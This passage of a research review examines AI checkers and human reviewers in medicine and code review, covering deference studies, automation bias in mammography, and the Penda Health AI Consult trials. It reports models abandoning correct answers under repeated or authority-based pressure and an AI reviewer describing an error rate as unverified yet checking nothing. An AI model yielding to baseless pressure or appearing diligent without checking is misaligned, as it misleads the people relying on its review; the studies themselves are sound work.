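| Clinician 9 of 9, AI 0 of 9 | 11.1% | 69.5% |

Sonnet 5 was 20 times as likely to switch when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong if it saw no record, but about six times as likely if it saw the perfect record. This is hard to call irrational, because a reader who really had got nine cases in a row wrong should defer far more often than Sonnet 5 did. The danger is that the model could not check whether the record was true.

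The models were swayed more by explanations than by rank. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its wrong answers when a medical student gave a valid explanation, compared with 36% when a specialist gave none. But the models also abandoned about 30% of their right answers when given a plausible explanation invented to support a wrong one. This matters for any checker that reads a doctor's notes or a programmer's account of a change, since people usually have reasons for their mistakes.

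Repeating a challenge also makes some models abandon correct answers, even when the user adds no evidence. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, challenged models three times in a row on medical questions the models had answered correctly. By the third challenge, GPT-4o had abandoned 16% of its answers when the user only asked it to check again, and 96% when the user claimed to be a senior doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 abandoned their answers much less often, although they were no better than GPT-4o at answering the questions initially.

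Newer models seem to do better, at least with patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one that was neither its original first choice nor the patient's. So counting only the times a model adopts the human's answer can understate how much the pressure affects it.

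Developers can train a model to keep its correct answers under pressure, but it may then reject valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of keeping a correct diagnosis when challenged. After training, it kept 99.8% of its right answers through three challenges, up from under 2%. But when the researchers gave it valid evidence that an answer was wrong, it accepted the correction only 60% of the time. A different training method raised that figure to 98%, but the resulting model was much worse at resisting baseless challenges.

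### Checking less because the work seems reliable

In all of these experiments, the AI looked at the case and then changed its answer or had the chance to. A checker can also miss an error because it trusts the work and doesn't examine it.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. An AI had written the briefs, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about checking people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up any line in the filings, and a log recorded each lookup. Of 40 briefs, 12 (30%) contained a planted error.

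The reviewer missed no errors when it was told the true error rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and missed nine of the 12 errors.

The reviewer could recognise mistakes, and it corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes. Not checking would waste an expected 18 minutes at a 3% error rate and 180 minutes at 30%. The reviewer weighed these times sensibly but used a false error rate.

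This suggests a different remedy from the one for deference. A firmer reviewer would have missed the same errors, because it would still have had no reason to look. Requiring a minimum number of lookups would have helped, as would leaving out the claim about the error rate. Saying that a senior accountant prepared the figures might have a similar effect to that claim, but Lijo didn't test this.

Earlier verdicts can mislead a checker too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge marked answers from 0 to 5 after seeing a previous score that the researchers had picked at random. Unlike a doctor's opinion, that score contained no information about the answer, so any pull towards it was an error. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence.

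In code review, the author's description of a change could have the same influence. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges of code, describes a simple test for this. The researchers left two pieces of code unchanged and added either a statement that one was a refined version of the other or a long note defending one of them. If the verdict changes, the added text must be the cause. A software team could run this test on its own AI reviewer without knowing which code is better. It could also vary the author's name or seniority, whose effect on AI code review seems to be largely unstudied.

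### Remedies and the context they cost

The main remedies differ in how much they hide from the checker.

| Remedy | What the checker loses |
|---|---|
| Blind first pass | The human's answer and reasons, until it has recorded its own |
| Hiding the human's answer throughout | Any chance to examine the human's reasoning |
| Instruction to verify | Nothing |
| Separate comparison after both have judged | The human's answer while reading, and often the case itself while comparing |

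#### Blind first pass

Software can run a blind first pass by sending the AI the case in one request and the doctor's answer in a later one. In the Everett trial, the doctors pasted in both together. The AI can also work in the background and show its answer only after the doctor has committed to a view.

Lopez and colleagues warn that AI answers can echo the clinician's even in workflows meant to keep the two apart. In their experiment, the models received the clinician's list in the same prompt as the case, with an instruction not to mimic it. The result is a good argument against relying on that instruction, but it doesn't show that the echoing would persist if the models answered without seeing the list.

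Having the model answer first isn't enough, however. In most of the experiments on pressure, including the pilot with the radiologist's claims, the model gave its own answer before it received the human's, then replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A blind first pass works only if the system saves the model's first answer and shows it to the human, whatever the model says later.

Blinding also removes useful evidence. A doctor's diagnosis may reflect things they noticed while examining the patient but left out of the notes, so a checker that can't see the diagnosis will raise more false alarms. The blinding may also be incomplete. A doctor who suspects a cold will tend to record the signs of a cold, so the notes can steer the AI toward that diagnosis even after it is deleted.

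#### Hiding the answer or its source

An AI reviewing code needs some context, but a team can still hide the author's name, the approvals so far and any claim that the change is safe. If the team hides the whole description, the AI may find a crash but can't tell whether the code does what the author intended. One compromise is to give the AI the original request for the change, preferably written by someone other than the author, and withhold the author's defence of the solution.

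A hospital could show the AI the diagnosis without saying who made it. The controlled test of GPT-5-mini suggests that this might recover some accuracy when the clinician is wrong. But the AI would then give a specialist's opinion no more weight than a student's, even when the specialist has good reason to know better.

#### Instructions to verify

Instructions are easy to add and withhold no context from the AI, but they have had mixed results. They failed to keep the AI independent in the Everett trial. When Roy and colleagues told their models to verify automated findings against the image, the share of cases in which Haiku 4.5 gave way to the tool fell from 83% to 50%. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 also improved, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. Roy and colleagues tested the instruction only with the tool's claims, so it may not stop the models from giving way to a radiologist.

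In Lijo's experiment, telling the AI to treat the stated error rate as unverified made almost no difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A hospital that looks for signs of caution in the AI's explanations could easily conclude from this that the AI had been careful.

A statement of doubt from the human worked better. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the clinician admitted they were not confident. Without that sentence, a clinician's list that lacked the right diagnosis reduced the share of answers containing that diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1% for GPT-5 without reasoning. The added sentence closed that gap and preserved the benefit of a good list. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the clinician's most dangerous recommendations. The sentence would also be untrue if the clinician was confident, and adding it to every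 case would hide real differences in confidence.

#### Separate comparison

Separation is most complete when the human and the AI each record a reading and a later step lists the differences without changing either reading. The chest X-ray software described earlier works roughly this way, so neither reading can influence the other.

If the comparison step isn't given the case, it can't determine which reading is right, so a person has to review every difference. In the X-ray study, very few of those differences were real misses. Giving the comparison step the case would let it filter out some false flags, but it could then favor the doctor's reading for the wrong reasons.

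Hiding who made each reading might make the AI less likely to give way. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right 59.4% of the time when the advice named only a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy was 82.9% when the advice named both the wrong and the right diagnosis without saying how many clinicians supported each, but fell to 62.4% when it added that four of five clinicians favoured the wrong one. Part of the gain from naming both must come from showing the model the right answer, and in a real comparison both readings may be wrong. But the drop after the vote count is a good reason to label the two readings A and B, in random order, and leave out who made them.

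## Experiments on how the AI's reading changes the human's

Seeing the AI's reading can also change how a person judges a case. If the AI flags something harmless, the person may accept the flag. If the AI leaves a real problem unmarked, the person may search less carefully or drop a correct suspicion. Psychologists call both automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions over one's own judgement. The second error is harder to notice, because a wrongly accepted flag usually leads to a test that comes back negative, while a mammogram with an overlooked cancer gets filed with the normal ones.

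### Cancers the AI left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) looked for both harms in ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged the same 60 at least six weeks later with a commercial AI's marks on the screen. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, among them 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

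| Median result for the ten readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity on cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

The readers caught most of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but little more than half as many with the AI switched on.

An eye tracker showed that they also searched slightly less on these cases, with 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers missed the tumours because they searched less. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked straight at a tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

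More surprisingly, the AI's false alarms went with fewer false recalls among healthy women. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI displayed three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried about the same spot.

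Another possibility is that the readers, who all did the unaided round first, simply recalled fewer women in the second. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. One piece of evidence against this is Hall's report that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases the AI got wrong. The readers also had little experience with AI, so they may not yet have learned how far to trust it.

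A developer could reduce the AI's misses by lowering its threshold, but that would put more marks on the screen. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

The test contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. Readers then miss an additional 3.2% of all cancers, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. An AI can therefore harm readers' performance on the cancers it misses and still improve their performance overall.

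*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Radboud University, describes an experiment in which twelve Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms both with and without AI. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. With the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area around a tumour instead of 4.4. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Looking at less of the breast did no harm on average, because the AI usually directed the radiologists to the right part.

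### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Experience seems to offer some protection. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
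|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't measure how much harm the suggestions did. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. A wrong rating also doesn't always change whether a woman is called back. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

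In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein says that an AI's mistakes can lead radiologists into errors they would not make alone. In the experiment behind that remark, five radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan, first alone and then in three sessions with invented AI results. They missed 2.7% of the cancers when reading alone, but between 21% and 33% of the same cancers when the AI results wrongly labeled them normal. For healthy patients wrongly labeled abnormal, the radiologists' false alarms rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%.

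Unlike the mammogram readers, these radiologists did accept false flags, perhaps because the AI output they saw was different. The pretend AI gave a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud, whereas the mammography AI scored each spot, so readers could see when a flag was weak. The decisions also differed, since a radiologist may order an extra scan on fairly weak evidence.

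In one session the pretend AI also drew a box around each suspicious area. The radiologists then missed fewer of the cancers on X-rays it had labeled normal, even though those X-rays had no boxes. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, which the radiologists could spend on the unmarked X-rays. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain the improvement. The result is also based on only four cancers, or 20 readings per session.

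Detection software had similar effects before modern AI. Alberdi and colleagues found that, on cancers the software had missed, readers who used it were right 21% of the time, while a separate group without it was right 46% of the time. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software's prompts helped weaker readers and hurt stronger ones. Some of this is to be expected, because a strong reader makes few mistakes that the software could fix and many correct judgements that it could lead them to change.

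The AI seems to have pulled Gommers's twelve radiologists towards a common threshold for recalling women, without making the strong ones worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The four who found the fewest cancers alone went from finding 73% to 89% with the AI, while the three who found the most slipped from 89% to 86%. Some of this is chance, since the best and worst performers in any group tend to move towards the middle when tested again. But two of the weakest four, who had cleared 99% of the healthy women when reading alone, cleared fewer with the AI, and two of the strongest three, who had recalled many healthy women, recalled fewer. None of the twelve had a noticeably lower AUC with the AI.

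That could still matter in a programme where two people read every mammogram. If both see the same AI marks and their readings become more alike, they will probably catch fewer of each other's misses.

### Written advice

A language model gives advice in fluent prose, which may make its errors harder to spot than a misplaced box. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such errors in a randomised trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions.

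The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 30% of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably understates the effect on those who did. The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect the physicians, but the course may still have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring, though it is a weaker test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients and gave specialists a report before the appointment. When the researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot, they did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the reports wholesale. But if the chatbot's errors misled the doctors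 of a few patients, a comparison of all the notes could easily miss it. The chatbot was also gathering information for the doctor rather than checking a judgement.

### What happens in code review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 professional developers to review small programs containing planted problems, such as duplicated code and faulty logic. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, or from a perfect review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the perfect review but told the developers that an AI had generated it.

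| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

The developers reported more issues when they had GPT-4's review, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers working alone. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as more serious than the additional ones GPT-4 raised.

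That 50% is lower than one might expect, because GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the other 58%, as they did when working alone, the total would have been about 71%. Instead they added roughly eight percentage points, or about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. This calculation mixes averages with medians, and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Still, the developers' comments clustered on the lines GPT-4 had already marked, which suggests that they searched less on their own.

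None of the AI reviews saved time, not even the perfect one. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. Reviewing times varied widely, so the increases in the table could be due to chance.

GPT-4 is old, and a current model would presumably find more of the planted problems. The developers kept nearly everything in the perfect review and so reported almost all the planted problems. This suggests that a better AI would improve the final review, but the developers might not catch much of what it still missed.

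An earlier experiment found less harm from seeing someone else's comment. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed a code change with three planted bugs, two of the same type and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs.

When an existing review comment pointed out a bug that reviewers rarely look for (a missing value passed into a function), 13 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the second bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. A comment about an ordinary logic error made no clear difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are useful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs.

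The evidence for the last part is thin. Across both code changes, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment (63%) found the bug of the other type, compared with 30 of the 42 who saw no comment (71%). That gap could be chance, but a study of this size could also miss a moderate amount of harm. Still, one comment plausibly does less harm than a full AI review, because a list of a dozen issues gives the impression that the rest of the code has been checked and a single remark doesn't.

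### Before, during or after the human's reading

In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's output before they had formed a view. If that causes the trouble, delaying the output should help.

Gommers tested a partial delay in showing the AI's marks. Nine radiologists each read 150 mammograms three times, in random order and at least 18 days apart. They read once without AI, once with all the AI's marks visible from the start, and once with the marks hidden until they pressed a button. The table shows the share of cancers they recalled.

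| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers the AI scored correctly | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Cancers the AI missed | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| All cancers | 73.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |

The table gives only weak evidence that the button is a good compromise. The middle row covers the cancers the AI missed, and the overall figures imply that there were only nine of these among the 75. Nine radiologists read each one, so the percentages in that row amount to 22, 16 and 10 detections out of 81 readings. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

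AUC, which uses the radiologists' full suspicion scores, gives clearer results. On cases the AI got right, AUC rose from 0.90 without AI to about 0.97 with either version. On cases the AI got wrong, it fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with the button and 0.21 with immediate marks. The timing of the marks made no significant difference in either group of cases. Even without AI, the radiologists did worse than guessing on the cases the AI got wrong, which is another sign that the same mammograms are hard for people and AI.

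Neither version let the radiologists form a view entirely on their own, because even when the marks were hidden, the screen immediately showed the AI's overall rating of the mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated suspicion. For every cancer the AI missed, the radiologist therefore saw a "low" rating from the start. Gommers notes that hiding this rating as well remains to be tested. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred the button, and three of those seven would have liked the rating hidden too.

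In the Everett trial described earlier, one group of doctors committed to an answer before consulting the AI. But the comparison of scores covers all the cases together, so it can't show whether answering first protected those doctors when the AI was wrong.

### When people dismiss a correct flag

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of an AI first reader with that of a human one. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case they saw boxes drawn by the first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. AI and human boxes looked identical, and the researchers revealed who had drawn them in half of the cases. The second reader could accept, reject or add boxes, and made the final decision.

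The final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one. The AI was the weaker first reader, with a specificity of 71.5%, against an average of 84.5% for the radiologists. Second readers partly made up for this. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one, mostly because second readers rejected the AI's false alarms. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading.

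This is the opposite of automation bias, and it also led to errors. Across the whole experiment, first readers correctly flagged cancer 316 times. The second readers dismissed 13 of those flags, all of them from the AI. If the AI made about half of the correct flags, the second readers dismissed roughly 8% of its correct flags.

In six of the 13 dismissals, the second reader didn't know that the first reader was an AI, so prejudice against machines doesn't seem to be the main reason. The cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The AI's false alarms probably mattered too. Of 420 areas it marked, 304 were not cancer, so it was sensible for a reader to give its marks less weight than a radiologist's, although this will sometimes lead the reader to dismiss a real tumour. Sossavi and colleagues also cite a Swedish trial in which readers in consensus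 discussions gave less weight to an AI's flags than to radiologists'.

Auditors may face a stronger version of this problem. When software flags an unusual entry, the client's staff can usually explain it. After many flagged entries have turned out to be innocent, an auditor has good reason to expect the next one to be innocent too.

The second readers corrected 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms but only 20 of their 52 misses. This may be because missed cancers are harder to see, or because people check the boxes in front of them more carefully than the rest of the image. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that read without a first opinion.

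### Who gets blamed

Radiologists who overrule an AI also have to think about lawsuits. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors considered an invented malpractice case. A radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it alone and then again with the AI's result.

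Nearly 75% of the jurors in the single-reading version decided the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% in the double-reading version. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both, so the extra reading didn't help the patient. A hospital could therefore have a legal reason to adopt double reading even if it didn't improve diagnosis. But the jurors were responding to a short written case, and a real jury would hear expert witnesses argue about the case.

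*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which mock jurors blamed a radiologist more for a miss if an AI had caught it. The jurors were more lenient if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

This gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they doubt. The chest X-ray experiment found a hint of this effect. The radiologists accepted 86.0% of the false flags when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and 80.5% when they believed the hospital would delete it. The difference is only about two readings in 40, but no real patient or lawsuit was involved, so the pressure could be stronger in practice.

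### Recording the human's judgement first

Several researchers recommend that people commit to a view before seeing the AI's. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to use an AI review only after finishing their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's ratings, and suggests that radiologists write down their unaided impression first. These recommendations are sensible, but they are inferred from experiments that mostly showed people the AI's output early, not from tests of committing to a view first.

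An unaided first reading should help most with the search, because someone who hasn't seen the AI's output can't skip part of an image just because the AI left it unmarked. But people who know that an AI will check their work may search less carefully from the start. This habit is unlikely to show up in a few laboratory sessions, so it is better to look for it in longer trials, like the one in Kenyan clinics.

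Readers can also change a judgement after recording it. A radiologist could note a suspicious spot, see that the AI left it unmarked and delete the note. A clinic could prevent this by letting the AI add findings but never remove them. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, that rule would have kept sensitivity on the AI's missed cancers at 71% instead of letting it fall to 39%. It would also have lost the improvement on healthy women, because readers couldn't have withdrawn their own false alarms. A milder rule would send the case to another reader whenever someone wants to withdraw a finding after seeing the AI's result.

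Recording a view before seeing the AI's may also make people too stubborn. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis has a reason to defend it, and could dismiss a correct flag that would have persuaded them before. Dratsch, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, suggests other safeguards that could work alongside a recorded first view, such as showing how probable each AI output is and making sure users feel accountable for their own decisions.

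The added time depends on how much people reread. In Gommers's study, radiologists took about 32 seconds per mammogram without AI and 35 seconds with it. At those speeds, reading 1,000 mammograms without AI would take 8.9 hours, and rereading them all with it would add 9.7 hours. If the software reopened only the cases where the AI had marked something the radiologist hadn't, and that happened in 5% of cases, rereading those 50 at 35 seconds each would add about half an hour.

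The 5% is an assumption, and an AI with many false alarms would reopen far more. The comparison should also use the time people actually spend when they can see the AI's marks from the start. Gommers's radiologists and Tufano's developers did not work faster with the marks visible, so asking for an unaided reading first may slow people down less than it seems to.

If a clinic or software team records people's judgements before and after they see the AI's output, it can also count how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they did the reverse.

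## Randomised trials in screening and primary care

Experiments on test cases can show how a checker changes what people write or decide. To learn whether patients do better, researchers have to give the checker to some clinicians and not others, then follow the patients. They have done this in large trials of AI Consult, the checker in the Nairobi clinics, and of AI in Swedish breast screening.

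### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health, which runs the clinics, first built a version that clinicians had to ask for help by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom and colleagues. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

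- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed tonsillitis and ordered a blood test, which showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells. AI Consult pointed out that the diagnosis didn't mention anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. The evidence was already in the record, but the tool can't take account of a symptom that nobody wrote down.

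Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also wanted fast replies, so it preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length. After some re-engineering, replies took under three seconds on average.

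Penda set the thresholds mostly by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs always triggered a red alert. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history did too, and clinicians saw far too many alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much longer histories than the clinics normally take, so Penda loosened that threshold. It also stopped the tool from flagging missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics don't routinely take. Another problem was a loop in which acknowledging one red alert set off a check of half-written notes, which produced another red alert. Penda added the green tick after testing showed that, without it, clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

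### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits from early 2025 (the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579). OpenAI funded the study and helped to write it. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The table covers the study's main seven weeks, with error rates calculated from the reported reductions.

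| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Switching the tool on was not enough to achieve this. In the first month, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with AI and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians without it, for whom the software recorded the alerts but didn't show them. Penda then chose respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with AI and stayed at about 40% without. The reductions in the table therefore reflect this management campaign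 as well as the tool.

The share of visits in which the tool's first output was red also fell, from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Most ways of judging a checker would miss that benefit, because they count only the errors it catches. But the measure comes from AI Consult itself, so clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red output. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without.

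Some evidence supports this less flattering explanation. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 rated them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may favour notes written with a language model's feedback.

The ratings also give a rough idea of what the tool misses. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last output on the treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%. The colours are informative, but a clinician who took green as clearance would be wrong quite often. Some of these errors are debatable, because when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29).

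Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients seek help elsewhere may be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek it (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

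### Treatment failure in the randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that better tested whether patients benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Researchers who didn't know which group a patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Family physicians judged each case from a summary that left out the clinician's group.

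Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%), an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more of them.

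Such a reversal can happen when the groups contain different mixes of patients. The trial randomised clinicians rather than individual patients, so each clinic's patients were not split evenly between the groups. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic in the trial, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the AI group would look worse for that reason alone.

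The table shows how this could work. The patient numbers and totals are real, but the division of failures between clinics is invented, because Agweyu and colleagues don't report it.

| | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zimmerman | 60 of 1,088 (5.5%) | 28 of 401 (7.0%) | 0.78 |
| Other 15 clinics | 42 of 3,605 (1.2%) | 66 of 4,253 (1.6%) | 0.75 |
| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 1.08 |

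In this example, patients do better with AI both at Zimmerman, the clinic with the most failures, and elsewhere. The AI group still does worse overall because 23% of its patients come from Zimmerman, compared with 9% of the control group's. Comparing patients within clinics and then combining the results gives an odds ratio of about 0.76. The trial's model does something similar for all 16 clinics. It also allows for differences between individual clinicians, which keeps a few busy ones with many failures from dominating the result.

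The adjusted figure is probably fairer, because differences between clinics shouldn't count for or against the AI. But it depends on the statistical model and is still compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues translate it into a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. There were too few hospital admissions and deaths to settle the question, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group.

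### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them and mostly so in another 42.4%. It was neutral about 4.0%, and considered 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% clearly so. This is very good compared with the re-reading studies, where it was common for most flags to be wrong. But these ratings don't quite measure precision, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician hasn't made a mistake.

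Clinicians followed the advice fully after 19.5% of the alerts, partly after 57.3% and not at all after 23.2%. The panel thought their decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if it considered every decision to follow the advice fully unjustified, it must have considered at least 521 of the other 805 decisions unjustified too. Clinicians seem to have lost much of the benefit by following only part of the advice in mostly sound alerts.

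In an earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the AI's advice. The physicians found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of the replies (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes. The researchers reported that clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

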